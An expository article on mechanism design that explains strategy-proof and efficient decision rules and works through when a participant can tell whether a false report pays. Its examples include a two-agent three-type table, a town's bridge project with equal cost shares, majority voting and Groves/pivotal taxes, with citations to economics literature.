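# Strategy-proof and efficient decision rules, and when an agent can tell whether a false report pays

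## Decision problems, type profiles and the two definitions

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns reports from several people or organisations into one decision. Examples include elections, auctions, school admissions and consultations on whether to build a bridge. Each participant knows something the others do not, usually how much each possible decision is worth to them, and this knowledge affects the decision only through their report. A false report may therefore benefit a participant. A bidder can understate what a painting is worth to her, and a resident who wants the bridge can exaggerate how much he wants it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies which rules remove the incentive to report falsely and what must be given up to do so.

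An agent is anyone who reports to a rule, such as a player, bidder, voter or student. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by reporting falsely. It is efficient if it always selects the decision with the greatest total value to the agents. Many rules have only one of these properties. Theorists later took up the more practical question of whether an agent can find out that a false report would help, harm or change nothing. The answer depends on what the agent knows about the rule and about the other agents.

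Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey that accompanied that year's Nobel prize in economics. In 1972 he added the concept of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible, Ledyard (1989) explains in *Incentive Compatibility*, if its participants have nothing to gain by breaking the rules. In the July 1973 issue of *Econometrica*, Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that under every significant voting system without an element of chance, voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. By contrast, Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams* in the same issue, considered a conglomerate whose managers may gain if they "lie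 and send false information to the head", and worked out payments that make accurate messages the managers' best choice.

### The decision problem

Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018), in *Sequential mechanism design*, set out the ingredients in a compact form. There is a set $D$ of possible decisions, and there are agents numbered 1 to $n$. Agent $i$ has a set $\Theta_i$ of possible types. A type, written $\theta_i$, is the agent's private information, and it fixes how much each decision is worth to that agent through a value function: $v_i(d, \theta_i)$ is the worth of decision $d$ to agent $i$ when $i$'s type is $\theta_i$. A type profile $\theta = (\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n)$ lists one type for each agent. The decision rule $f$ assigns a decision $f(\theta)$ to every type profile. All of this together,

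$$(D, \Theta_1, \ldots, \Theta_n, v_1, \ldots, v_n, f),$$

is a decision problem. Events then run in this order:

1. Each agent $i$ receives a type $\theta_i$.
2. Each agent $i$ reports a type $\theta'_i$, which may or may not be the true one.
3. A central planner looks up $d = f(\theta')$ and tells the agents the decision.
4. Each agent $i$ gets $v_i(d, \theta_i)$.

The planner works from the reported type $\theta'_i$, but in the last step the agent's value depends on the true type $\theta_i$. A bidder who claims that a painting is worth 100 to her, when it is worth 60, improves her chance of winning it, but the painting is still worth only 60 to her.

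The usual assumption is that everyone knows the value functions, but only agent $i$ knows its type $\theta_i$. In the auction example in the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design*, all the bidders know that winning the object is worth the winner's valuation and losing is worth nothing, but they can't calculate what winning is worth to another bidder without knowing that bidder's type. Narahari (2012) makes the same assumption in *The Quasilinear Environment*. Because the value function $v_i(d, \theta_i)$ depends only on agent $i$'s own type, it can't represent cases where one agent has private information about what the object is worth to the others, such as when only one bidder knows that a painting is a forgery.

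The notation $\theta_{-i}$ means the profile without agent $i$'s type, so $(\theta'_i, \theta_{-i})$ is the profile in which $i$ reports $\theta'_i$ and the others report $\theta_{-i}$.

### Strategy-proofness

Take an agent $i$ with true type $\theta_i$, a false report $\theta'_i$ that $i$ might make, and a list $\theta_{-i}$ of what the others report. The truth leads to one decision, $d_{\text{true}} = f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$, and the lie to another or to the same one, $d_{\text{false}} = f(\theta'_i, \theta_{-i})$. The rule $f$ is strategy-proof if

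$$v_i(d_{\text{true}}, \theta_i) \;\ge\; v_i(d_{\text{false}}, \theta_i)$$

for every agent, every true type, every false report and every list.

For any true type and any reports by the others, each agent values the decision that follows from the truth at least as much as the decision that follows from any lie. The true type $\theta_i$ is the last argument on both sides because lying can change the decision but not the agent's tastes.

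The inequality does not depend on whether the other agents are honest. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, make this clear by letting the others' reports be any list of numbers, with no link to what those agents really want. An agent facing a strategy-proof rule therefore has no use for information about the other reports, because the inequality holds for every $\theta_{-i}$ and the truth is a best report whichever one applies. The dissertation chapter includes this in its definition, under which telling the truth is optimal "even when the types reported by the other agents are already known".

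The same chapter defines a weaker property, Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, under which the leak could help an agent. It requires a truthful report to be best only on average, over a probability distribution of types that everyone shares, and only if the other agents report truthfully. A rule can satisfy this property even if a false report would do better against some particular $\theta_{-i}$, and an agent who learned that the others had reported that $\theta_{-i}$ would want to change the report.

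The inequality is also weak, so, as Osborne and Rubinstein remark, the true type need not be the only optimal report. In the extreme case, a rule takes the same decision whatever anyone reports. It is strategy-proof because no lie can gain anything, but every lie is also exactly as good as the truth. Their example is majority rule over a project that some people like and others dislike. Each person reports a number, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, and the project goes ahead if more than half of the numbers are positive. Someone who would gain 3 and reports 300 changes nothing, while reporting a negative number can only help to block a project she wants. A strategy-proof rule therefore guarantees that no one does better by lying, but whether a particular lie can hurt the person who tells it has to be checked separately.

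*Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) calls a false report profitable if, against one given $\theta_{-i}$, it leaves the agent strictly better off than the truth does. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when no agent of any type ever has a profitable misreport, so one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is not strategy-proof.

Proving case by case that none exists can be laborious. With $n$ agents and $k$ types each, there are $n \cdot k \cdot (k-1) \cdot k^{n-1}$ comparisons of a true report with a false one, or 900 billion for ten agents with ten types each. In practice, proofs use a general argument about the rule, as the one for majority rule did.

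### Efficiency, and what it measures

Add up what a decision $d$ is worth to each of the agents when their types are $\theta$. The sum is the total value of $d$, written $V(d, \theta) = \sum_j v_j(d, \theta_j)$. A decision rule $f$ is efficient if

$$V(f(\theta), \theta) \;\ge\; V(d, \theta)$$

whatever the type profile $\theta$ and whatever the alternative $d$. In words: at every type profile, no other decision has a larger total value than the one the rule picks.

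The planner never sees the true types, though. The rule $f$ takes the agents' reports as input, so an efficient $f$ maximises total value according to those reports, and if they are false, the decision can be poor. Some writers define efficiency in a way that avoids this gap. In the lecture slides *Quasilinear Mechanisms; Groves Mechanism*, a mechanism is efficient if the choice it produces in equilibrium, where each agent acts in their own best interest given how the others act, maximises the sum of true valuations. Under that definition, a rule that gives agents reason to tell harmful lies is not efficient. Apt and Estévez-Fernández define efficiency as a property of $f$ alone, which makes it easy to examine separately from honesty.

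Economists also use Pareto efficiency, an older and weaker notion. A decision is Pareto-efficient if no other decision is better for some agent and worse for none. Suppose two agents must choose between decisions $x$ and $y$. An agent of type A values $x$ at 2 and $y$ at 0. An agent of type B values $y$ at 3 and $x$ at 0. If one agent is an A and the other a B, then $x$ and $y$ are both Pareto-efficient, because switching from either to the other makes one agent worse off. Only $y$ maximizes total value, which is 3 for $y$ and 2 for $x$.

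When agents can pay each other, Pareto efficiency and maximizing total value nearly coincide. In the lecture slides' example, if the choice is $x$, B can offer A 2.50 to accept $y$ instead. A then has 2.50 instead of 2, and B has 0.50 instead of nothing, so both prefer the swap. No outcome that includes $x$ is therefore Pareto-efficient once payments are possible. Narahari proves more generally that, for agents with no outside source of funds, an outcome is Pareto-efficient exactly when the decision maximizes total value and the payments among the agents sum to zero. The payments must sum to zero because any money that leaves the group could have gone to one of its members without making the others worse off.

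Without money, or when values have no common unit, as with voters who only rank candidates, there is no sum to maximise and only Pareto efficiency applies. Even when the sum makes sense, maximising it may not be the right goal. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a project that two rich people would each pay 100 to have, and that would badly hurt 99 poor people, who could each offer only 1 to stop it. The total is 101 in favour, so the project is efficient in the technical sense, which does not imply that it is fair.

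### Two agents, three types

We can use types A and B to show how the two properties conflict. Let both agents have the same possible types, at first only A and B, and let $f$ be the efficient rule. Then $f$ chooses $x$ for two As (total value 4 against 0 for $y$), $y$ for two Bs (6 against 0), and $y$ for an A and a B (3 against 2).

This rule is strategy-proof. If an A claims to be a B, the decision is $y$ whatever the other agent reports, and $y$ is worth nothing to an A. If a B claims to be an A, the decision changes only when the other agent also reports A, and then it changes from $y$, which the B wants, to $x$.

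Now suppose there is a third possible type, C. A type C agent prefers the same decision as a type A agent, but more strongly, valuing $x$ at 5 and $y$ at 0. The efficient rule for the three types is shown below, with the total value of the chosen decision and then that of the other decision in brackets.

| | Other reports A | Other reports B | Other reports C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports A** | $x$ (4, 0) | $y$ (3, 2) | $x$ (7, 0) |
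| **Agent reports B** | $y$ (3, 2) | $y$ (6, 0) | $x$ (5, 3) |
| **Agent reports C** | $x$ (7, 0) | $x$ (5, 3) | $x$ (10, 0) |

Suppose an agent of type A faces an agent of type B. Truthful reports lead to $y$, which is worth 0 to the type A agent. If that agent reports type C instead, the decision becomes $x$, which is worth 2, so the rule is no longer strategy-proof. The values of types A and B have not changed. The rule fails even if no agent is of type C, because the planner has to treat a report of C as true.

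The next table covers every possible lie. Each number is what the decision is worth to the agent at the true type.

| True type | Report | Other reports A | Other reports B | Other reports C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A (truth) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A | C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | B (truth) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | C (truth) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
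| C | B | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An A never does worse by reporting C than by reporting truthfully, and does better against a B, so C is a dominating misreport. In that case the A gains 2 and the B loses 3, so total value under the true types falls from 3 to 2, even though the rule is efficient for the reported types. The B cannot prevent this by changing its report, since every report against a C leads to $x$.

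Each of the nine pairs of reports has a single efficient decision, so the rule in the table is the only efficient one. To get strategy-proofness, the planner must therefore give up some value or add payments, such as taxes on the agents. For example, the rule that chooses $y$ whenever any agent reports B is strategy-proof, but when one agent is type B and the other is type C, the agents get a decision worth 3 instead of one worth 5.

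### Three questions about a false report

It is easy to run together three questions that an agent might ask about a lie, and they call for different knowledge.

*Does this false report pay against these reports?* The agent compares two numbers in a single column. An agent of type A facing a reported B, for example, compares the 0 from reporting truthfully with the 2 from reporting C. The agent must know their own type, what the others have reported, and which decisions the rule gives for the two reports being compared. They don't need to know the others' true types, or the others' value functions if they can look up the decisions in a published table. An agent who has been told only that the rule is efficient also needs the others' value functions, to work out which decision the rule will give.

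Whether a lie can ever harm the agent depends on a whole row. The agent doesn't need to know what the others have reported, but must know which reports they could make and how the rule treats each one. If the lie harms the agent in even one column, harm is possible. To be sure that the lie can't do harm, the agent has to check every column or find an argument that covers them all.

*Can it ever pay?* Answering this takes the same knowledge, but now the answer is yes if the false report pays in even one column. A rule is strategy-proof when the answer is no for every false report by every type of every agent. An agent who learns from a reliable source that a rule is strategy-proof therefore knows that no false report will pay, even without knowing the other agents' possible types or much about how the rule works.

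What the agent learns about the others shortens the rows. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, build their definition around this. They write $E$ for the information set, meaning the set of reports by the others that the agent still considers possible. Let $d_{\text{true}}$ and $d_{\text{false}}$ again be the decisions that follow from the truth and from the lie against a given list of the others' reports. The lie is a dominating misreport relative to $E$ if

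$$v_i(d_{\text{false}}, \theta_i) \;\ge\; v_i(d_{\text{true}}, \theta_i)$$

against every list in $E$, with a strict inequality against at least one of them. If the agent knows the other reports exactly, $E$ has one member, and a dominating misreport is simply a profitable one. If the agent knows nothing, $E$ contains every possible list. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) draws the consequence that a larger information set makes a dominating misreport harder to find, since the lie has to survive more cases.

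The table confirms this, although an A with no information already has a dominating misreport, C. If the A learns that the other agent is not a B, only the first and third columns remain. Reporting C then gives 2 and 2, the same as the truth, so the A no longer gains from it. Information can also remove the risk from a misreport. An A who reports B gets 0 instead of 2 if the other agent reports A. Once the A knows that the other report is B or C, reporting B gives 0 and 2, the same as the truth.

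Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018), in *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?*, note that a voter may be able to manipulate an election without knowing it, because she also considers possible a situation in which she could not. They distinguish two degrees of knowledge. A voter may know that some false vote would benefit her in every situation she considers possible, but not which one, because it varies with the situation. Or she may know a particular false vote that would benefit her in all of them, and only then can she act on what she knows.

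By this standard, an uninformed A in the example does not know that a lie would be profitable. The other agent might also be an A, in which case the truth already leads to $x$, which A cannot improve on. Bakhtiari and colleagues use the same idea, that everyone else might share the voter's preferences, to prove a result about plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins. They show that a voter who knows only her own preferences can never know that she has a profitable lie. The uninformed A still has good reason to report C if it only wants to avoid regret, because it can be sure that the lie will not leave it worse off, even though the lie may not help.

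Each lie in the table can only help the agent or can only harm it, because there are only two decisions. The efficient rule then uses only the margin by which each report favours $x$ over $y$, which is 2 for an A, −3 for a B and 5 for a C. It adds these margins and takes $x$ if the sum is positive. Raising one's own margin can change the decision from $y$ to $x$ but never from $x$ to $y$, so an agent who wants $x$ can exaggerate without risk, and can only lose by understating the preference.

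This can fail when there is a third decision $z$. Let type G value $x$ at 3 and $y$ at 2, type H value $y$ at 4, and type K value $z$ at 4 and $y$ at 1, with everything else worth 0. A G facing a K gets $z$, worth 0 to it, by reporting truthfully, and $y$, worth 2, by reporting H. A G facing another G gets $x$, worth 3, by reporting truthfully, and only $y$ by reporting H. So even a G that knows the whole rule cannot tell whether to report H without some idea of what the other agent will report. If the other agent can only be a G or a K and reports truthfully, reporting H gains on average when the chance of a K is above one third.

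## A shared project paid for in equal parts: a false report that pays whatever the others say

Suppose a town must decide whether to build a bridge that all its residents could use. Economists call this the public project problem, and *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives a standard version. The bridge costs $c$, and there are $n$ agents. Agent $i$'s type $\theta_i$ is what the bridge would be worth to that agent in money, zero or more, before anyone pays for it. If the town builds, every agent pays the same share, $c/n$, whatever he or she reported. Write $d = 1$ for building and $d = 0$ for not building. Then

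$$v_i(d, \theta_i) = d\left(\theta_i - \frac{c}{n}\right),$$

so an agent gains from the bridge if its worth to that agent exceeds the share, and loses if it falls short. The town asks all agents for their types and builds if and only if the reported types add up to at least $c$.

This rule is efficient, as Apt and Estévez-Fernández show. The $n$ shares add up to $c$, so the total value of a decision is $V(d, \theta) = d\,(\sum_j \theta_j - c)$. Building therefore has a higher total value than not building exactly when the types add up to more than $c$. If they add up to exactly $c$, both decisions have a total value of 0 and the town may take either.

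Suppose $c = 30$ and there are three agents, Anna, Bram and Carla, so each agent's share is 10. In one of the *Primer*'s examples, their types are 6, 7 and 25. The sum is 38, which exceeds $c$, so the town builds. Anna loses 4, Bram loses 3 and Carla gains 15, so the total value is 8.

### Reporting $c$ or 0

Now let the types be 4, 3 and 22, as in the *Primer*'s other example. They add up to 29, so if everyone is honest, the town doesn't build the bridge and Carla gets 0. If she reports 23 instead, the sum reaches 30, the town builds it, and she gets 22 − 10 = 12. So the rule is not strategy-proof.

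Carla needed to know that the others' reports totaled 7 in order to choose 23. She could have reported 30, the whole cost, without knowing this. Nobody can report less than 0, so the town would then have built the project no matter what the others reported.

The general argument needs only the sum of the others' reports, which we can call $S$. Consider first an agent whose type is above $c/n$. Reporting $c$ guarantees the bridge, the decision this agent prefers. The truth leads to the same decision if $S \ge c - \theta_i$, and to no bridge otherwise. Reporting $c$ is therefore never worse than the truth, and it is better whenever $S$ is below $c - \theta_i$. (An agent whose type is $c$ or more can already force the bridge honestly, and has nothing to gain.)

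An agent whose type is below $c/n$ wants to keep the sum low, and 0 is the lowest possible report. It changes the decision only if $S$ is at least $c - \theta_i$ but still below $c$. In that range the truth would have tipped the town into building, at a loss to the agent, and a report of 0 prevents it. With types 6, 7 and 25, Carla's and Bram's positions look like this:

| Agent and true type | Sum of the others' reports | Value from the truth | Value from the false report |
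|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, 25, reports 30 | below 5 | 0 | 15 |
| | 5 or more | 15 | 15 |
| Bram, 7, reports 0 | below 23 | 0 | 0 |
| | from 23 to just below 30 | −3 | 0 |
| | 30 or more | −3 | −3 |

Both lies are dominating misreports. No other report could do better than either, since Carla always gets the decision she wants and Bram gets it whenever any report of his could bring it about. An agent whose type is exactly $c/n$ doesn't care what the town does, so all reports are equally good for that agent.

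An agent only has to compare her own value for the project with her share of the cost. Carla needs to know the cost, how many people are splitting it and how the town decides. She doesn't need to know the others' types or guess how honest they are.

An agent may not know whether a false report will change the outcome. Suppose the types are 6, 7 and 25, and Carla reports hers truthfully. If only Anna reports 0, the reports sum to 32, and if only Bram does, they sum to 31. The town builds the bridge in both cases. If Anna and Bram both report 0, the sum is 25 and the town doesn't build it. Neither can tell beforehand whether reporting 0 will help, but each can be certain that it won't hurt.

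Carla can guarantee the project because reports have a lower limit. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant in which people report their net gain or loss, with no limit on either, and the project goes ahead if the sum is positive. A supporter can still exaggerate without risk, but no number guarantees success, because somebody else may report a larger loss. A bigger exaggeration is always at least as good and sometimes better, so a supporter has no best lie.

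### What the misreports cost

If all three agents follow their own interest, the town learns only that somebody wants the bridge. In the table's third set of types, Anna and Bram have no use for the bridge, so their best report, 0, is true.

| True types | Sum | Best reports | Values if the town builds | Total value | Total value of the efficient decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 25 | 38 | 0, 0, 30 | −4, −3, 15 | 8 | 8 |
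| 4, 3, 22 | 29 | 0, 0, 30 | −6, −7, 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 11 | 11 | 0, 0, 30 | −10, −10, 1 | −19 | 0 |

In the first row, the lies cancel out and the town makes the right decision. In the last row, Carla gains 1 by making the other two pay 20 for something they will never use.

The town always builds a bridge worth having. If the true types add up to more than $c$, their average is above $c/n$, so at least one agent's type is above the share and that agent will force the bridge. But the town also builds bridges that aren't worth the cost, because one supporter is enough, however little the others want it. That supporter's type is above $c/n$, so the loss is always below $c - c/n$. This bound is 20 for three agents and approaches the full cost as the group grows. If 100 people split the cost of 30 and the bridge is worth 0.31 to one of them and nothing to the rest, she gains 0.01 by reporting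 30 and the group as a whole loses 29.69.

Making the rule strategy-proof would not by itself fix this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the revelation principle, which says that any outcome agents reach in equilibrium under one mechanism can also be reached by a mechanism that asks for their types and gives them no reason to lie. For the bridge, the town could announce that it will build if at least one reported type is above the share. Carla then has no need to exaggerate, because reporting 11 works as well as reporting 30, and honest reports from Anna and Bram do not trigger building. This new rule is strategy-proof, but at types 0, 0, 11 it makes the same bad decision as the old rule does when everybody lies.

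### Which way people lie, and whether they do

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that it is in each person's selfish interest "to give false signals" about public goods, meaning that people would pretend to care less about them than they do. Carla does the opposite because her share of the bridge's cost is fixed, so she saves nothing by understating how much she wants it.

If the town instead splits the cost in proportion to the reports, Anna can gain from Samuelson's kind of lie. With honest reports of 6, 7 and 25, she pays 4.74 and comes out 1.26 ahead. If she reports 0, the town still builds the bridge, she pays nothing, and she comes out 6 ahead. But if Bram and Carla report only 27 between them, an honest report gets Anna the bridge for 5.45, while a report of 0 leaves her without it. Any understatement can backfire in this way, so Anna needs a good idea of the others' reports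 before she lies, whereas under equal shares she can lie without that risk.

In a follow-up article a year later, *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson described the "fatal inability" of any decentralized market or voting mechanism to reach the best outcome. He considered whether a community might train its members to state their valuations honestly, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, but such rules would not hold people who stood to gain by breaking them. According to the Academy's survey, economists generally shared his pessimism until the early 1970s, when Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found taxes that solve the problem.

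It is less clear how much people lie in practice. *Estimating the demand for public goods* (Bohm, 1972) reports an experiment in which residents of Stockholm stated how much they valued watching a new television programme. The organisers promised to show it if the statements added up to 500 kronor. One group would pay whatever they stated, which rewards understatement. Another would pay a flat 5 kronor, which put anybody who valued the programme at more than that in Carla's position. The average statements were 7.61 and 7.73 kronor, which were not significantly different, and Bohm concluded that economists may have exaggerated the risk of misrepresentation. This evidence is limited, because the instructions pointed out the temptation to both groups and argued against it, and Bohm had no independent measure of what the programme was worth to each person.

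In 1981 Schneider and Pommerehne, in *Free Riding and Collective Action*, avoided the first of these difficulties by not telling their 47 economics students in Zurich that they were in an experiment. The students believed that a publisher was offering advance copies of their professor's textbook. First they bid against each other for a few copies, which gave an estimate of what the book was worth to them. Then they were told that they could all get a copy if they and students elsewhere pledged a total of 4,200 francs, with any excess reducing the pledges proportionally. Finally they heard that a foundation would cover any shortfall, so that a pledge of half a franc secured a copy. The students understated the book's value to them, as the theory predicts, but only modestly.

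Both experiments suggest that some people forgo a profitable lie, but neither justifies relying on this honesty when large sums are at stake. With the sum rule, a single dishonest supporter can cause the wrong decision.

### Majority voting on the same bridge

An obvious response to exaggeration is to cap the reports. Apt and Estévez-Fernández study a version in which each type lies between 0 and a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 20 for everyone and the cost is still 30. Supporters report 20, opponents report 0, and the town builds if there are at least two supporters. With a cap of 30, one supporter is enough, and with a cap of 10 it takes all three. The cap therefore sets how many supporters are needed, and a cap of 20 amounts to majority voting among three people. If everyone reports either 0 or the maximum, the town could reach the same decisions by asking for a yes or a no.

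Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, as the previous section showed, but it doesn't take into account how much each person values the project. With types 6, 7 and 25, Anna and Bram vote no, the bridge fails by two votes to one, and the town forgoes a gain of 8. With types 11, 11 and 0, the majority votes yes and the town builds the bridge at a loss of 8. The loss from wrongly refusing a project has no upper limit. If the types were 9, 9 and 1,000, the majority would turn down a gain of 988.

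The rule that adds up the reports is efficient but not strategy-proof, and majority voting is strategy-proof but not efficient, so neither property implies the other. No rule with equal shares and no other payments can have both, and Anna, Bram and Carla's two sets of numbers are enough to prove it.

Under a strategy-proof rule, if the others' reports are fixed, all of Carla's types above her share of 10 must lead to the same decision. If 22 and 25 led to different decisions, Carla would gain by misreporting when her true type was the one that left the town without a bridge. By the same reasoning, all types below the share must lead to the same decision, and both results hold for every agent. So if the types change from 6, 7, 25 to 4, 3, 22, one agent at a time, the decision never changes, because nobody crosses the share. But an efficient rule must build at 6, 7, 25, where the total value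 is 8, and must not build at 4, 3, 22, where it is −1, so no strategy-proof rule is efficient here.

The problem remains even if the agents can compensate each other. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) cites the textbook result that no mechanism for this project is both efficient and strategy-proof if the payments among the agents must always sum to zero. *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems* (2008) states this result for every positive cost and any number of agents from two up. A town that wants both properties must therefore accept that, for some reports, money will leave the group or come in from outside.

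## The same project with taxes: how an agent checks that a false report can only harm

Carla could exaggerate without risk because a higher report made the bridge more likely and left her share of the cost at 10. A tax that depends on the reports can remove this advantage. The town now works out two things from the reported types: a decision $f(\theta)$, and a tax $t_i(\theta)$ for each agent, which is negative if the agent pays and positive if the agent receives money. An agent's payoff is the value of the decision $d$ plus the tax:

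$$u_i = v_i(d, \theta_i) + t_i.$$

Economists call such payoffs quasilinear. They rest on the assumption that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor, so values and taxes can be added together. With taxes, a rule is strategy-proof if no false report can give an agent a higher payoff than a true report.

### Groves taxes

Suppose that $f$ is efficient. Write $V_{-i}(d)$ for what a decision $d$ is worth in total to everyone except agent $i$, according to their reports. A Groves tax gives agent $i$ the amount

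$$t_i(\theta) = V_{-i}(f(\theta)) + h_i(\theta_{-i}).$$

The term $h_i$ can be any function of the others' reports alone. An efficient rule with taxes of this form is a Groves mechanism.

Every Groves mechanism is strategy-proof, and *Mechanism Design* contains a proof of a few lines. Let $\theta_i$ be agent $i$'s true type and $\theta_{-i}$ whatever the others report, true or not, and write $\theta = (\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$. If $i$ reports $\theta'_i$, the town takes the decision $d' = f(\theta'_i, \theta_{-i})$, and $i$'s payoff is

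$$v_i(d', \theta_i) + V_{-i}(d') + h_i(\theta_{-i}) = V(d', \theta) + h_i(\theta_{-i}).$$

Apart from $h_i$, the agent's own value and the tax add up to the total value of $d'$. No report by $i$ can change $h_i$, so $i$ does best when the town takes the decision with the greatest total value at $\theta$. If $i$ tells the truth, the reports are $\theta$ and an efficient rule takes that decision, so no false report can do better.

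According to Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), Clarke had proved this in 1971 for types that are a single number. Groves and Loeb proved it in 1975 for agents who can report everything they know. Groves's 1973 paper dealt with participants who can communicate only part of what they know.

An agent who knows that the rule is efficient and that the taxes have the Groves form can conclude from the theorem that a false report cannot make her better off, even if she has no idea what the others want. She does not yet know whether a false report could hurt her.

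### The pivotal mechanism on the bridge

The simplest choice is $h_i = 0$, but it is expensive. With types 6, 7 and 25 and a cost of 30, the town builds, which is worth −4 to Anna, −3 to Bram and 15 to Carla. Anna would receive the 12 that the bridge is worth to the other two, Bram would receive 11 and Carla would pay 7. The town would have to cover the difference of 16, which is twice the bridge's total value to the three of them.

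The pivotal mechanism avoids this by subtracting the most that the others could have had from any decision:

$$t_i(\theta) = V_{-i}(f(\theta)) - \max_{d \in D} V_{-i}(d).$$

No agent ever receives money under this tax, so the town needs no outside money. An agent pays the loss that her report causes the others, and pays nothing if the chosen decision is the best one for the others as a group. For the sale of a single object, the pivotal mechanism is the second-price auction.

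In the bridge example, the agent's tax depends on the others' reports only through their sum, $S$. The other two together pay 20 if the town builds, so building is worth $S - 20$ to them. If the town builds although $S$ is below 20, the agent pays a tax of $20 - S$. If it doesn't build although $S$ is above 20, the agent pays a tax of $S - 20$. Otherwise the tax is zero.

| Agent and type | Sum of the others' reports | Value of the bridge after the share of 10 | Tax | Payoff |
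|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 6 | 32 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Bram, 7 | 31 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Carla, 25 | 13 | 15 | −7 | 8 |

Carla is the only agent who changes the decision. Without her, the bridge wouldn't be built, and Anna and Bram would pay nothing. Building it leaves them 7 worse off between them, so Carla pays a tax of 7. None of that money goes to Anna and Bram, who still end up worse off than if nobody had proposed a bridge.

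The tax also removes the gain of 12 that Carla could get by reporting 23 when the types are 4, 3 and 22. If she makes the same report now, she pays a tax of $20 - 7 = 13$, and her payoff is $22 - 10 - 13 = -1$, compared with 0 if she tells the truth.

### What a false report costs

The loss of 1 is also the total value that the false report destroys, since a bridge worth 29 costs 30. This holds in general. In the Groves proof, the payoff from the truth and the payoff from a false report contain the same $h_i(\theta_{-i})$, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. With $d_{\text{true}}$ and $d_{\text{false}}$ for the decisions that follow from the two reports,

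$$u_i(\text{truth}) - u_i(\text{false report}) = V(d_{\text{true}}, \theta) - V(d_{\text{false}}, \theta).$$

Apt and Estévez-Fernández state this as a lemma with two parts. If the false report leads to the same decision as the truth, the agent's payoff is the same. If it leads to a decision with a different total value, the agent is strictly worse off, because an efficient rule picks a decision with the greatest total value when the agent reports truthfully. The payoff is also unchanged if the false report leads to a different decision with the same total value. The total value combines the agent's true type with the others' reports, so the formula is correct even when the others are lying.

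The types are again 6, 7 and 25. If Anna reports 0, the reports add up to 32 and the town still builds. Her tax stays at zero and her payoff at −4. If Carla reports 15, the sum falls to 28, the town doesn't build, and she pays no tax because the others didn't want the bridge. Her payoff drops from 8, the total value of the bridge net of its cost, to 0.

The next table gives Carla's payoff for every possible sum $S$ of the others' reports, with her true type still 25.

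| Sum of the others' reports | Reports 25 (truth) | Reports 30 | Reports 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | 0 | $S - 5$, a loss | 0 |
| from 5 to just below 15 | $S - 5$ | $S - 5$ | 0 |
| from 15 to just below 20 | $S - 5$ | $S - 5$ | $S - 5$ |
| 20 or more | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Without taxes, Carla's best choice was to report 30. With taxes, that report never leaves her better off than the truth, and it costs her up to 5 when the others care little for the bridge. Understating costs her up to 10, when $S$ is just under 15.

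A false report can hurt someone else even when it doesn't affect the liar. When Anna reports 0 instead of 6, Carla's tax rises from 7 to 13, because Carla now seems to be imposing the bridge on people who value it even less. Anna's payoff doesn't change, so the tax gives her no selfish reason to lie or to tell the truth.

### One set of reports is enough

An agent who faces Groves taxes knows that she can't gain from a false report. She can check whether it could harm her without knowing what the others will report. Apt and Estévez-Fernández point out that an agent who knows the whole decision problem can look for a single list of the others' reports at which the false report changes both the decision and the total value. If she finds one, she should report the truth, because the false report would make her worse off at that list and could never make her better off.

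In the bridge problem such a list exists for almost every pair of types. Suppose that types can be any non-negative numbers. Take two different types, one true and the other false, and let $a$ be the smaller and $b$ the larger. The town decides differently on them if $S + a$ is below $c$ and $S + b$ is at least $c$, that is, if

$$c - b \le S < c - a.$$

If $a$ is below $c$, the others can always report a sum in this range that is above its lower end. Building is then worth $S + \theta_i - c$ in total, which is not zero whichever of the two types is true, so the false report makes the agent worse off. For Carla's types 25 and 15, the range runs from 5 to 15 and includes the sum of 13 from the example.

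The check fails if the true type and the reported type are both at least $c$, because the others cannot report less than 0 in total and the town builds in either case. Somebody who values the bridge at 40 can report 35 and be certain of losing nothing. That lie doesn't change anybody else's tax either, because a report of 30 or more ensures that no other agent is pivotal. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, define a stricter standard than strategy-proofness, under which the truth must be the only report that is best against everything the others might do. They remark that this is slightly stricter than necessary, since a false report that leads to the same outcome does no damage.

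Whole-number types create another exception. Suppose Carla's type is 25 and she reports 24. This changes the decision only if the others' reports sum to exactly 5. The true sum is then 30, which equals the cost of the bridge, so the total is the same whether or not the town builds. Her understatement is therefore harmless whatever the others report. Overstating by 1 can hurt her. If she reports 26 and the others' reports sum to 4, the town builds a bridge worth 29, and she loses 1. The two cases differ because the town builds when the sum equals the cost.

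### How long the check takes

Suppose there are ten agents and types are whole numbers from 0 to 30. The nine other agents can report in $31^9$ ways, or about $2.6 \times 10^{13}$, and a program that tried a million of these a second would need about ten months. But the town's decision and the agent's tax depend only on the sum of the nine reports, which takes 271 values, from 0 to 270. The project costs 30, so the town builds it regardless of the agent's report once the other reports sum to at least 30. Only the 30 sums from 0 to 29 matter, and the agent can use the inequality for $S$ to check them all without a search.

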